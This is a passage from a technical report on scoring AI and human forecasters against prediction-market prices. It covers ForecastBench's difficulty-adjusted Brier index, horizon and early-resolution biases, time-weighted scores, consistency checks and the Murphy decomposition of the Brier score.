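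exp( aⱼ (1 − sₖ)(θᵢ − bⱼ − ρₖ) )

In this formula θᵢ is the forecaster's skill, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and ρₖ is a constant for each possible score. The weight aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. Psychometricians call this the question's discrimination, which is different from the discrimination of a set of forecasts. The skill estimate is essentially a sum of the forecaster's Brier scores, weighted by aⱼ.

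Bo and colleagues fitted the model to data from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters. Among 241 very active participants, the skill estimates separated superforecasters from the rest by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for average Brier scores. In simulations with 80% of the forecasts missing, the estimated skills still correlated at 0.85 or higher with the true ones.

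The gain in predicting future accuracy was much smaller. For 130 people who stayed for a fourth year, the skill estimates explained 39% of the variance in that year's Brier scores, and earlier Brier scores explained 37%. Atanasov and Himmelstein review two seasons of another tournament, where the item response model was slightly less consistent across separate sets of questions than a simpler transformed Brier score. The correlations were 0.30 for the model and 0.36 for the transformed score in one comparison, and 0.53 and 0.54 in the other.

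One drawback is that the weights depend on the outcomes. The model fitted poorly for 13 of the 32 events that broke with the status quo, compared with 7 of the 120 that kept it. Poorly fitted events had an average weight of 0.3, against 2.3 for all events. Suppose that nine of ten questions keep the status quo and have a weight of 2.3, while the tenth breaks with it and has a weight of 0.3. A forecaster who always gives change a probability of 0 and one who always gives it 0.2 have the same average Brier score, 0.10. With the weights, the total penalty is 0.3 for the first forecaster and 1.0 for the second. A benchmark meant to reward credible probabilities for rare events should avoid such weights.

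The rounding also turns 0.91 and 0.999 into the same forecast, which matters on ForecastBench because many of its questions are near-certain. The model assumes each forecaster is equally skilled on every topic, so it handles specialists no better than fixed effects do.

### Why subtracting the price can't change some rankings

A leaderboard that shows each forecaster's lead over the market may seem to reward something different from accuracy. When everyone answers the same questions, it doesn't. Let Aⱼ be the price's Brier score on question j and Sᵢⱼ the forecaster's. The average difference is

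average of (Sᵢⱼ − Aⱼ) = (average of Sᵢⱼ) − (average of Aⱼ)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it shifts all their scores equally and doesn't change their ranking.

The result also holds when the questions differ, if the scores are then fitted with a two-way fixed-effects model. Given any fit of the raw scores Sᵢⱼ with question effects γⱼ, replacing each γⱼ with γⱼ − Aⱼ and keeping the forecaster effects gives a fit of the differences Sᵢⱼ − Aⱼ with exactly the same errors. The reverse replacement works as well, so the best fits have identical forecaster effects, and their question effects differ only by the price term Aⱼ.

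Vaticinus Research, which develops its own forecasting systems, checked both results on ForecastBench data. In each of 25 rounds, ranking the models by their lead over the market price gave the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Of the 130 configurations in the July 2024 round, 14 of the top 15 had the market price in their prompts, including the top one, which used GPT-4o.

Using a price difference without fixed effects can change the ranking of forecasters who chose their own questions. The choice of method affects the ranks of the 23 superforecasters in that round who answered at least 20 market questions, and the table gives the ranks of four of them.

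| Superforecaster | Raw Brier score | Difference from the price | Two-way fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| F01 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| F02 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| F15 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| F17 | 17 | 2 | 4 |

F15 ranks as either mediocre or the best of the group, depending on how scores are adjusted for difficulty. A question counts as hard under the price difference if the market got it wrong, and under fixed effects if the other superforecasters did. Each forecaster answered 20 to 56 questions, so neither ranking is reliable enough to determine how good F15 is.

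### ForecastBench's rule step by step

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard uses both methods. It estimates difficulty with two-way fixed effects on data-series questions, which have no price, and uses the squared error of the due-date price on market questions. Dominus reports that the institute relies on the price alone for market questions so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it.

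For market questions, the calculation is:

1. Subtract the price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, and average the differences.
2. Add C, the average Brier score of the due-date price over all resolved market questions.
3. Convert the result to the Brier Index, (1 − √score) × 100.

Adding C returns the differences to the Brier scale. A program that answers every question with 0.5 scores 0.25 after step 2, the same as its raw score.

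In August 2026, the superforecasters had a raw score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the market price scored 0.1003 on the same questions, a difference of −0.0173. Adding C, which was 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596. Its square root is 0.244, and the index is 75.6.

The overall index depends on whether scores are averaged before or after taking the square root. In Murphy's copy of the April 2026 leaderboard, the superforecasters score 63.9 on data-series questions and 80.3 on market questions. These average 72.1, but the published overall index is 70.9, evidently because ForecastBench averages the two adjusted Brier scores, 0.130 and 0.039, before taking the square root. Murphy's own comparison tables average the indexes instead, and he notes that this can rank methods differently.

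The square root also keeps the index from being strictly proper, a point the institute had to correct. Only linear transformations are sure to preserve properness. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% does best by reporting 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues show that the distortion is already small with ten questions. If a forecaster faces N independent questions with the same probability q, its best report is roughly q + (q − 0.5)/N. For q = 0.7, that is 0.72 with ten questions and 0.704 with 57.

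Before adopting the adjustment, Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger tested it at the institute on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. Dominus gives the rank correlations between true skill and each score:

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulation is good evidence that some adjustment is better than none. The gap between the adjusted score and the peer score is less certain to carry over to real data, because it depends on how the simulation creates hard questions. The scenarios did include questions that forecasters found much harder or easier than the market did, which is the right thing to test. On real data, the institute found that about 70% of the models in the top quarter for market questions stay there after 50 days of forecasts,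 so new models appear only after 50 days.

### How the index drifted

The constant C changes whenever market questions resolve. The table shows how its rise in 2026 lowered the superforecasters' index.

| | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' difference from the price | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
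| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

On any one day, the same constant applies to every entry, so the drift doesn't change the ranking, but it does distort comparisons over time. Good Judgment reported in April that the best AI system scored 75.8 on market questions, and by August the best score was 76.6. The April score meant a difference of +0.0025 from the price, slightly worse than the market, and the August score meant a difference of −0.0220. If the April system's difference has not changed since, it would score 71.8 on the August scale, so the real gain was nearly five points rather than 0.8.

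A higher constant also narrows the gaps between entries. Near an adjusted score of 0.04, an improvement of 0.01 is worth about 2.5 index points, and near 0.06 it is worth only about 2. Reporting the difference from the price or fixing C at its value on a stated date avoids both problems. Charts of the leaderboard's history can also be misleading, because the downloadable file switches from Brier scores to the index in March 2026 without any change in its column names.

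### The score for copying the price

A forecaster who submits the due-date price on every market question has a difference of zero, so its adjusted score is C and its index was 72.3 in August. The price in the prompt was frozen ten days earlier. Copying it gives an adjusted score of 0.0845, which is 0.0076 worse, and an index of (1 − √0.0845) × 100, or 70.9.

Dominus proposes that ForecastBench draw this line on its leaderboard. Of the 273 entries, 204 scored at or below 70.9, the score for pure copying, and 239 scored at or below 72.3. Without the line, a reader can't tell that three quarters of the entries would have done as well or better by repeating a number from their prompt. The institute's own baseline models had a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still below the score for pure copying.

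A reference line has to be calculated on the same questions as the scores compared with it. Murphy includes a program without an LLM that submits the market price. It gets an index of 81.5 on his 200 market questions, while the line for the full pool is 70.9. Cassi's system gets 82.0 on the same market questions, which is 11.1 points above the full-pool line but only half a point above the program that submits the market price.

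Some benchmarks already report the market's score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the Prophet Arena benchmark, lists a market baseline with a Brier score of 0.187 in the same table as the models. Adding this row takes organizers almost no effort, and when everyone answers the same questions, it provides all the information that would be gained by subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's.

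### Whether a lead over the market depends on difficulty

Subtracting the price's squared error is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this by regressing forecasters' Brier scores on the price's score for the same question. If the assumption held, an increase of 0.1 in the price's score would go with an increase of 0.1 in the forecaster's. The actual increase was 0.067 (a slope of 0.674), so the subtraction adjusts too much in favor of forecasters with hard questions.

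The superforecasters' questions were harder than average, and the current rule credits them with the full gap of 0.0234 between the price's scores on their questions and on the whole pool. If the rule credited them with only 67.4% of that gap, their index would be 74.1 instead of 75.6. That 1.5-point drop is larger than the one point that separated them from Cassi's leading system.

However, the figure of 0.674 doesn't show that skill varies with difficulty. The price's squared error can be large because the question was hard to predict or because a likely event didn't happen. Suppose the price is a correct 0.90 and an underconfident forecaster always gives 0.80. When the event happens, the price scores 0.01 and the forecaster 0.04. When it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.64. The forecaster's score rises by 0.60 while the price's rises by 0.80, a pass-through of 0.75, even though every question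 is equally difficult.

Sorting questions by price avoids this problem, because the price is known before the outcome. Even then, the average forecaster compares best with the market when prices are near 0.5, as the section on selecting questions described. For example, if prices are right, a program that always forecasts 0.5 has an expected score difference from the market of (0.5 − m)² on a question priced at m. On questions priced at 0.5, it ties with the market and gets an index of 72.3. On questions priced at 0.02, the difference is 0.23 and its index is 45. The adjustment is supposed to make these two results equal.

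Weak forecasters with uncertain questions therefore gain the most from the rule, and weak forecasters with near-certain questions lose the most. The rule affects strong forecasters less. Among the 90 best entries, the question groups with the most and the least certain prices differ by only 0.013. But the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions is 0.0047, so moving about a third of one side's questions from the near-certain group to the most uncertain one would close it.

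Dominus checked whether the human questions had such a tilt. The superforecasters had more questions in the middle of the price range than the AI entries did, and fewer near-certain ones. Reweighting for this changed their difference from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favor, so the flaw in the rule explains almost none of their result.

Scores would still depend on question difficulty even if the true probabilities were known. *ForecastBench-Sim* uses questions about simulated worlds, so it can subtract the unavoidable part of the score exactly. Even so, in a set of rare events, three question types made up 21% of the questions but 36% of the remaining error (the excess log score) across 24 models.

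Designers can limit the damage by reporting the adjusted difference separately for easy and hard questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this without using the outcome to measure difficulty. It averages all systems' forecasts on a question and calls the question hard if the average is close to an even split. For each group, it reports the plain Brier score and the Brier score minus the question's average score. The groups depend on which systems take part, so a benchmark with market prices would do better to group questions by price.

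## Scoring forecasts made at different horizons

A question's difficulty also changes over time, because news changes the best available probability. Suppose a ceasefire has a 50% chance of being signed by the end of June, and talks in May will move that chance to either 80% or 20%. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 for a forecast made before the talks and 0.16 for one made after them. In general, if the best probability today is q and news will move it with variance V, the expected score after the news is q(1 − q) − V.

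A poor forecast made late can therefore look skilled. A forecaster who is 20 percentage points off the true probability after the talks has an expected score of 0.20, which is still better than that of the perfect forecaster who answered in April.

Forecasts do not always become more accurate as a question's resolution approaches. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that forecasters can be overwhelmed by late information or mistake noise for news. The blogger niplav compared forecasts on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people log predictions. Forecasts on the same question generally became more accurate closer to resolution, but forecasts on long-range questions did not score worse than those on short-range ones. Long-range questions may simply be easier, for instance because more of them ask about unlikely events. Organizers therefore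 need forecasts on the same questions at several dates to measure the effect of the horizon.

### A curve instead of an average

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before a question opens, fix the forecast dates by counting back from its scheduled deadline, for example 180, 90, 30 and 7 days.
2. Collect a forecast from every system on each date, and record the market price at the same moment.
3. After the deadline, group the forecasts by the number of days that remained. In each group, subtract the price's Brier score from the forecaster's and average the differences.
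4. Plot the average difference against the horizon, with its margin of error and the number of questions.

The reference forecast has to come from the same moment as the forecast being scored, for the reasons given in the section on reference forecasts. The example below shows what goes wrong when the times differ.

| | Horizon | Brier score | Market's score at that moment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
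| System A | 90 days | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| System B | 7 days | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.03 |

System B's raw score is less than half of A's, but A beat the market and B lost to it.

The groups should also contain the same questions. A question that opened 60 days before its deadline has no 90-day forecast, so the 90-day group contains only questions that were open for at least 90 days. If those are mostly about elections and the 7-day group is mostly about sports, the curve partly shows a difference between topics.

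### The early-resolution trap

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. These questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a benchmark has 100 such questions, each with a one-year deadline, and 40 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. One forecaster gives every question the correct probability, 40%, and another gives every question 90%.

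| Time since opening | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | Score of the 40% forecast | Score of the 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 9 months | 30 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 12 months | 40 | 60 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

For most of the year, the leaderboard shows the reckless forecaster far ahead. Scoring forecasts relative to the market price doesn't fix this. If the price was also 40%, the reckless forecaster seems to beat the market by 0.35 after three months but has lost to it by 0.25 at the end of the year. Adding questions about whether something will last, such as whether a minister will stay in office all year, doesn't fix it either. These questions resolve early only when the answer is "no", so a forecaster who overstates the pace of change gains on both types.

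This bias persists in a benchmark that keeps adding questions. Suppose a benchmark has added 100 of these questions every month for 18 months and scores everything that has resolved. Seven monthly sets are complete, with 280 "yes" and 420 "no" answers. The eleven newer sets add another 220 answers, all "yes". On this pool, the correct 40% forecast scores 0.269, which is worse than the 0.248 for a constant 54% forecast.

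The remedy is to score a question only after its scheduled deadline, even if the answer came earlier. But organizers would then have to wait a full year to score a model on one-year questions, and by then its developer will probably have replaced it.

Organizers can shorten the wait by asking about several deadlines at once. In the example, they could ask for the probability that each event happens by the end of March, June, September and December, and score each forecast at its own deadline. After three months, all 100 March questions have resolved, 10 of them "yes". A forecaster that honestly reports 10% on every March question scores 0.09 on average, and one that always reports 90% scores 0.73.

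Another way is to score open questions against the current price, as ForecastBench did in its original design. After three months, 90 questions are open and 30 of those events will still happen, so a well-informed price is about 33%. Over all 100 questions, the 40% forecast then scores 0.04 and the 90% forecast 0.29, which ranks them correctly. The drawback, described in the section on reference forecasts, is that copying the market's errors improves a forecaster's score until the questions resolve.

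### Horizons on ForecastBench

According to Karger and colleagues, ForecastBench's original data-series questions each have eight horizons: 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, and 3, 5 and 10 years. These questions avoid the early-resolution problem because the software looks up the value for each forecast on a fixed date.

Most resolved forecasts still have short horizons. Suppose a model has entered every two-week round for a year. Its forecasts have resolved for 26 rounds at the 7-day horizon, 24 at 30 days, 20 at 90 days, 14 at 180 days and none at one year. So 60% of its resolved data-series forecasts had horizons of 30 days or less. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, and their three-year forecasts come due only in July 2027. Good Judgment also complains that the resolved questions lean toward the shortest horizons.

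A new model looks better than it is if it is strong at short horizons and weak at long ones. The leaderboard adds a model after 50 days, when only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts have come due. Suppose a model beats the reference by 0.01 at those two horizons and loses to it by 0.02 at 90, 180 and 365 days. If each horizon counts equally, the model is on average 0.01 better than the reference when it first appears and 0.008 worse once all five horizons have come due. It would fall in the rankings without having changed. The difficulty adjustment doesn't prevent this, because it corrects only for horizons that are hard for everyone.

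Something like this may have happened in spring 2026 on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only data-series questions. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median in March, but only one still did by mid-April because more questions had resolved. Good Judgment calls the early result noise in a small sample. A real weakness in the models' longer-horizon forecasts would produce the same pattern, and distinguishing the two explanations would require separate scores for each horizon.

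Many of the market questions ask whether something will happen by a date, and they count as soon as the platform settles them. Events that happen can therefore enter the score before the deadline, while events that don't happen usually enter only after it. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, Dominus counts 57 as resolved. The other 33 were probably still open two years later, or annulled. Whether this favors the superforecasters or the models depends on which group expected more change. ForecastBench could avoid the problem by publishing a second market score that includes only questions whose scheduled deadline has passed.

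### How LLMs compare with the market over its lifetime

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten LLMs on 150 Kalshi markets, 30 each on politics, sports, macroeconomics, finance, and science and technology. Each market had at least $5,000 of volume and closed between October 2025 and January 2026. The markets lasted from 2 to 337 days, with a median of 89, and 73% resolved "no". Every model forecast each market at five checkpoints, after 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the market's life, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models never saw the price, and the search tool returned only results dated before the checkpoint.

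The table gives Brier skill scores for forecasts made with search, rounded to two decimals. A score of 0 means the forecasts were as accurate as the market's price at the same moment. The last column covers only "toss-ups", forecasts made when the price was between 40% and 60%.

| Model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | All stages | Toss-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 | −0.07 | +0.30 |
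| Kimi K2.5 | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.21 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 | −0.25 | +0.22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.00 | −0.07 | −0.31 | −0.62 | −0.91 | −0.27 | +0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.31 | +0.05 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.01 | −0.11 | −0.60 | −0.91 | −0.82 | −0.37 | +0.10 |
| Trinity Large | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.58 | −0.68 | −1.72 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
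| DeepSeek v3.2 | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.69 | −0.87 | −1.16 | −0.51 | +0.04 |
| Intellect-3 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −0.70 | −1.74 | −0.53 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 | −0.62 | −0.12 |

Four models beat the market just after it opened, but only Claude still beat it a quarter of the way through. By the end, every model was far behind the market. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices are based on few trades, so a model that searches the web can improve on them, while late prices already reflect most of what the public knows.

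The skill score exaggerates the decline because it divides by the market's Brier score. Each model's score for all stages is an average of its five stage scores, weighted by the market's Brier score at each stage. Solving for the weights from the ten models' unrounded scores gives roughly 30%, 25%, 19%, 16% and 10%, so the market's Brier score fell by about two thirds from the first checkpoint to the last. GPT-5.2's drop from −0.60 to −0.96 is almost entirely due to this division, since its gap to the market in Brier points was about the same at both checkpoints. Claude's Brier score improved by roughly 30% over the market's life, but Claude fell behind because the market improved much faster.

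*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) found even less improvement in two small models. The benchmark replays resolved Polymarket markets. A model can read only Reddit posts written before a chosen date, and the reference is the market's price on that date. Moving the date from 25% to 100% of each market's life hardly changed the models' Brier scores, and Qwen3-8B's score with access to the posts stayed near 0.21. Much larger models might have made better use of the later posts. The question set also favors models that read Reddit, because it includes only markets where the posts strongly supported the eventual outcome.

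The early advantage in TimeSeek may be partly an artifact of the models' training data. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among their models. The models therefore couldn't have seen the outcomes in training, but they could have seen news published between an early checkpoint and the cutoff. For example, an 89-day market that closed in mid-November opened in mid-August, so a model with training data up to October could have read about weeks of events that the opening price couldn't reflect. GPT-5.2's early advantage was larger without search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085), which fits this explanation, though one model is weak evidence. Organizers can avoid the problem by requiring every forecast date, not just the deadline, to fall after the cutoff.

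The models did best against the market on toss-ups, where the price was near 50%. Seven of the ten beat the market on these questions, but all ten lost badly when the price was below 10% or above 90%, with skill scores from −0.69 to −1.68. When Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 points, it was right in 81% of toss-ups and 20% of near-certain cases. The market's Brier score on toss-ups is about 0.25, so Claude's skill score of +0.30 means its Brier score was about 0.075 lower, which is a very large improvement. But the toss-up group has only 129 forecasts, several of them on the same markets, and the paper gives no margins of error. Prices are probably near 50% more often early in a market, so the early advantage and the toss-up advantage may be the same effect.

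Search also changes the shape of the curve. It improved every model's overall score, by 0.14 to 0.59, and generally helped most at the last checkpoint, but it lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and stage. On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search (−0.005) but scored −0.484 with it. A published curve should therefore come with a list of the tools the model had.

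TimeSeek defines its stages by the share of a market's life that has passed, rather than by the time remaining. At the 25% checkpoint, a 2-day market has a day and a half left and a 337-day market has more than eight months. Grouping forecasts by days remaining would show whether LLMs lose their advantage a certain number of days before resolution or at a certain stage of a market's life. Organizers should count those days back from the scheduled deadline, because the actual closing date of a market that ends early is not known when the forecasts are made.

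### Distant prices are a weaker reference

The market also becomes easier to beat at long horizons because its prices are more biased. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) explain this bias using the example of a trader who wants a 10% return for tying up money. If a contract that pays $1 costs 80 cents, this trader buys only if the chance is above 88% and bets against it only if the chance is below 78%. Buyers need a gap of 8 points and sellers only 2, so more would-be buyers stay away and the price falls toward 50%. The effect grows with the time until the question resolves.

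They tested this on 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets, all of which ran for about a month or longer. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger for trades made more than 100 days before the outcome was known than for later ones, in both political and other markets. Neither the size of a trade nor a market's total volume made a significant difference. Over all horizons, their estimate corresponds to a slope of 1.25 in the logit curve from the section on price biases, close to the 1.32 that Le found on Kalshi at long horizons.

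A model that only corrected market prices for this bias would show more skill as the horizon grows. Correcting a price of 0.80 to 0.874 improves the expected Brier score by 0.0055. In politics, the correction is to 0.928 and the improvement is 0.016, nearly as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench. Rising skill at long horizons is therefore poor evidence of foresight unless it also rises when measured against corrected prices.

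### Scoring forecasts that change over time

Forecasters on tournament platforms can revise their probabilities every day, and many join late. The organizers need a rule for combining a forecaster's daily errors into one score, and each rule rewards different behavior. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves "yes". Ann says 60% on the first day and raises it to 90% on day 51. Ben waits until day 91 and says 95%. The other forecasters' average Brier score is 0.20 for the first 50 days and 0.10 for days 51 to 90.

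| Rule | Ann | Ben | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average from the first forecast on | 0.085 | 0.0025 | Waiting until the answer is nearly known |
| Daily average, with missing days filled by the others' average score | 0.085 | 0.140 | Starting once one knows more than the group |
| Daily average, with missing days scored as a 50% forecast | 0.085 | 0.225 | Starting as soon as one knows anything |
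| The same, with later days weighted more | 0.048 | 0.203 | Starting early, and being right near the end |

The first rule was the usual one in research on superforecasters. The second, the mean daily Brier score, removes most of Ben's advantage, but he still benefits from other people's work while he waits. If the group forecasts well, waiting hurts his score only a little.

Schuler and colleagues propose the fourth rule, the time-weighted Brier score:

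score = Σ wₜ(pₜ − y)² / Σ wₜ

pₜ is the forecast on day t, and wₜ is a weight that grows over time. They recommend wₜ = t, so day 100 counts a hundred times as much as day 1. They argue that a late error shows worse foresight than an early one because the question gets easier over time. A decision-maker might want the opposite weights, since an early warning is usually more useful. They reply that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at the start.

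A comparison of the rules used Good Judgment Project data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. How a rule treats missing days mattered far more than how it weights days. The rules that fill in missing days gave nearly identical results, with regression coefficients between 0.94 and 1.00. The coefficients between those rules and the one that averages scores from the first forecast onward were only 0.63 to 0.69. The time-weighted score also separated superforecaster teams from everyone else most sharply. This is weak support for the weights, because superforecasters had already proved accurate and probably also forecast more diligently. In simulations, the time-weighted score lost its advantage when delay was unrelated to skill.

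Daily scores can bring back the early-resolution trap. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening on day 50 of a 100-day question and cannot happen on any other day. If the organizers average over the days the question was open, each early forecast has a weight of 1/50 when the answer is "yes" and 1/100 when it is "no". The forecast with the best expected score in the first 50 days is then 57% instead of 40%. If the weights grow linearly with each day, it is 73%. To keep the score proper, organizers can divide by the total weight of the scheduled period and count the days after an early answer as having no error.

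Metaculus uses two kinds of score for forecasts that can be updated. A spot score grades only the forecast standing at one set time, so it gives forecasters no reason to update afterwards. A time-averaged score weights each forecast by how long it stood and gives zero points for the time before the first one. In the time-averaged peer score, zero means doing as well as the average rival, so forecasters gain by starting early if they expect to beat that average and by waiting if they expect to fall below it.

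Most of these rules exist because human forecasters don't forecast every day. An LLM can forecast on any day the organizers choose, so querying every system on dates fixed in advance leaves no missing days to fill. The rules still matter when the reference is a crowd or panel whose members join and leave.

### Questions too distant to wait for

Organizers need a test for questions about 2036 that doesn't depend on the outcome. One option is to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI that says the Democrats and the Republicans each have a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone could bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins.

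They use that guaranteed profit as the measure of inconsistency. The forecaster's probabilities act as prices that move as someone trades, and the score is the largest profit a trader can lock in. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, the profit is

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

The formula gives zero when a + b = 1, about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.04 for two forecasts of 0.6. The threshold for failing a check is 0.01. One of the ten checks requires the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Another requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as likely as A. The second is especially useful for distant questions, because a forecaster who says 20% for an event by 2030 can't consistently say 15% for the same event by 2035.

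Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent LLM forecasters are also more accurate, using resolved questions from mid-2024. They took some questions from Metaculus and Manifold and generated the rest from news articles. Their second measure, which compares inconsistencies with random noise, had a correlation of 0.85 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.66 on the news questions. When scored with the profit measure, the check on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. Other checks were nearly useless, and the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions, meaning that forecasters who were more consistent on it did slightly worse.

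These correlations rest on few forecasters. For the 14 forecasters scored on the platform questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.95, and several of the 14 were the same model with a different prompt. General ability may also explain part of the correlation, since better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. But scores on a general knowledge exam had a correlation of only 0.55 with Brier scores on the same forecasting questions, so consistency was more strongly correlated with accuracy than general ability was. All the models date from 2024, and the relationship may be different for current systems.

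Paleka and colleagues also published a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks, built from 900 generated questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Organizers can score forecasters on it now. Once the questions resolve, they can also check whether the most consistent forecasters were the most accurate, which would be the first such test at a horizon of years.

Consistency checks can reveal a bad forecaster, but passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is good. A program that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and forecasts can be perfectly consistent with each other but all too high. The measure is also easy to game. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one check, its results on that check improved, but its accuracy and its results on other checks did not reliably improve. A developer who trained on published checks could top a consistency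 leaderboard without forecasting any better.

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to try hard on questions that resolve far in the future. Two separate groups consider the same question, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. The score is the squared difference between the prediction and that median, so someone who predicts 10% when the median is 12% scores 0.0004. The reasoning is that a careful group's median will be close to the best available estimate, so the best way to predict it is to work out the answer oneself. Scores are available within days.

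The score measures agreement, though, and two groups can agree on a wrong answer. If both say 2% and the true chance is 20%, everyone gets a perfect score. The score also discourages people from using information that the other group lacks. Someone with good reason to believe 30% who expects the other group to say 10% does best by reporting 10%. This is a serious limitation for AI systems. Two groups of copies of the same model will agree whether or not they are accurate. A model scored against a human panel gets its best score by imitating the panel, so the method can never show that the model forecasts better than people do.

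Organizers can test both methods on questions that resolve within a year by comparing each method's ranking of forecasters with the ranking by Brier score. If the rankings agree at 30, 90 and 365 days, that is some evidence that they would agree at ten years. The evidence is weaker for questions about events with no recent precedent, which are often why people ask about the distant future.

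## Separating calibration from information the price lacks

A model can beat the market price in two ways. It may use information that the price lacks, or it may only correct a bias in the market's probabilities, such as the favorite-longshot bias. Both improve the Brier score, so a leaderboard that shows only the score can't distinguish them. The difference matters for questions that have no market price to correct.

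### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy who ran the 2026 tests of AI forecasters) split the average Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the N forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in bin k, pₖ their average, and oₖ the share of those events that happened. Let o be the share that happened over all questions. Then

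miscalibration = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Many papers call the first two terms reliability and resolution. The table works through 100 forecasts, of which half came true.

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Frequency | Adds to miscalibration | Adds to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
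| 0.90 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.072 |

The Brier score is 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25 = 0.186. This forecaster is overconfident at both ends. Saying 0.20 and 0.80 instead would remove the miscalibration and lower the score to 0.178. Discrimination would stay at 0.072, because it depends only on how the forecaster groups the questions, not on the probability it gives each group. A program that answers 0.50 to every question is perfectly calibrated here but has no discrimination, so it scores 0.25.

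*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the formula in two steps. The first splits the score into miscalibration and the average variance of outcomes among questions with the same forecast. The second applies the law of total variance, which says that the variance of all outcomes, o(1 − o), equals the average variance within those groups plus discrimination, the variance of the groups' outcome frequencies.

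The same law links Murphy's terms to the q(1 − q) formula at the start of the report. If the true probabilities q were known, o(1 − o) would equal the average of q(1 − q) plus the variance of q. A perfect forecaster's discrimination therefore equals the variance of q, which is zero when every question is a coin flip. Comparing two forecasters' discrimination makes sense only if they answered the same questions.

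### Why small samples exaggerate miscalibration

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has some measured miscalibration, because the frequency in each bin differs from the true probability by chance. The expected size of this error is the sum of oₖ(1 − oₖ) over the bins, divided by N. With ten bins and an average oₖ(1 − oₖ) of 0.16, it is 1.6/N. For the 57 resolved market questions behind ForecastBench's superforecaster score, that is 0.028, which is larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market. For 1,000 questions, it is 0.0016. Chance increases measured discrimination by nearly as much, which leaves the Brier score unaffected but makes the forecaster's calibration look worse and its discrimination look better than they are.

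Ferro and Fricker published a correction in 2012, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out in full. It subtracts an estimate of the chance error:

corrected miscalibration = miscalibration − (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

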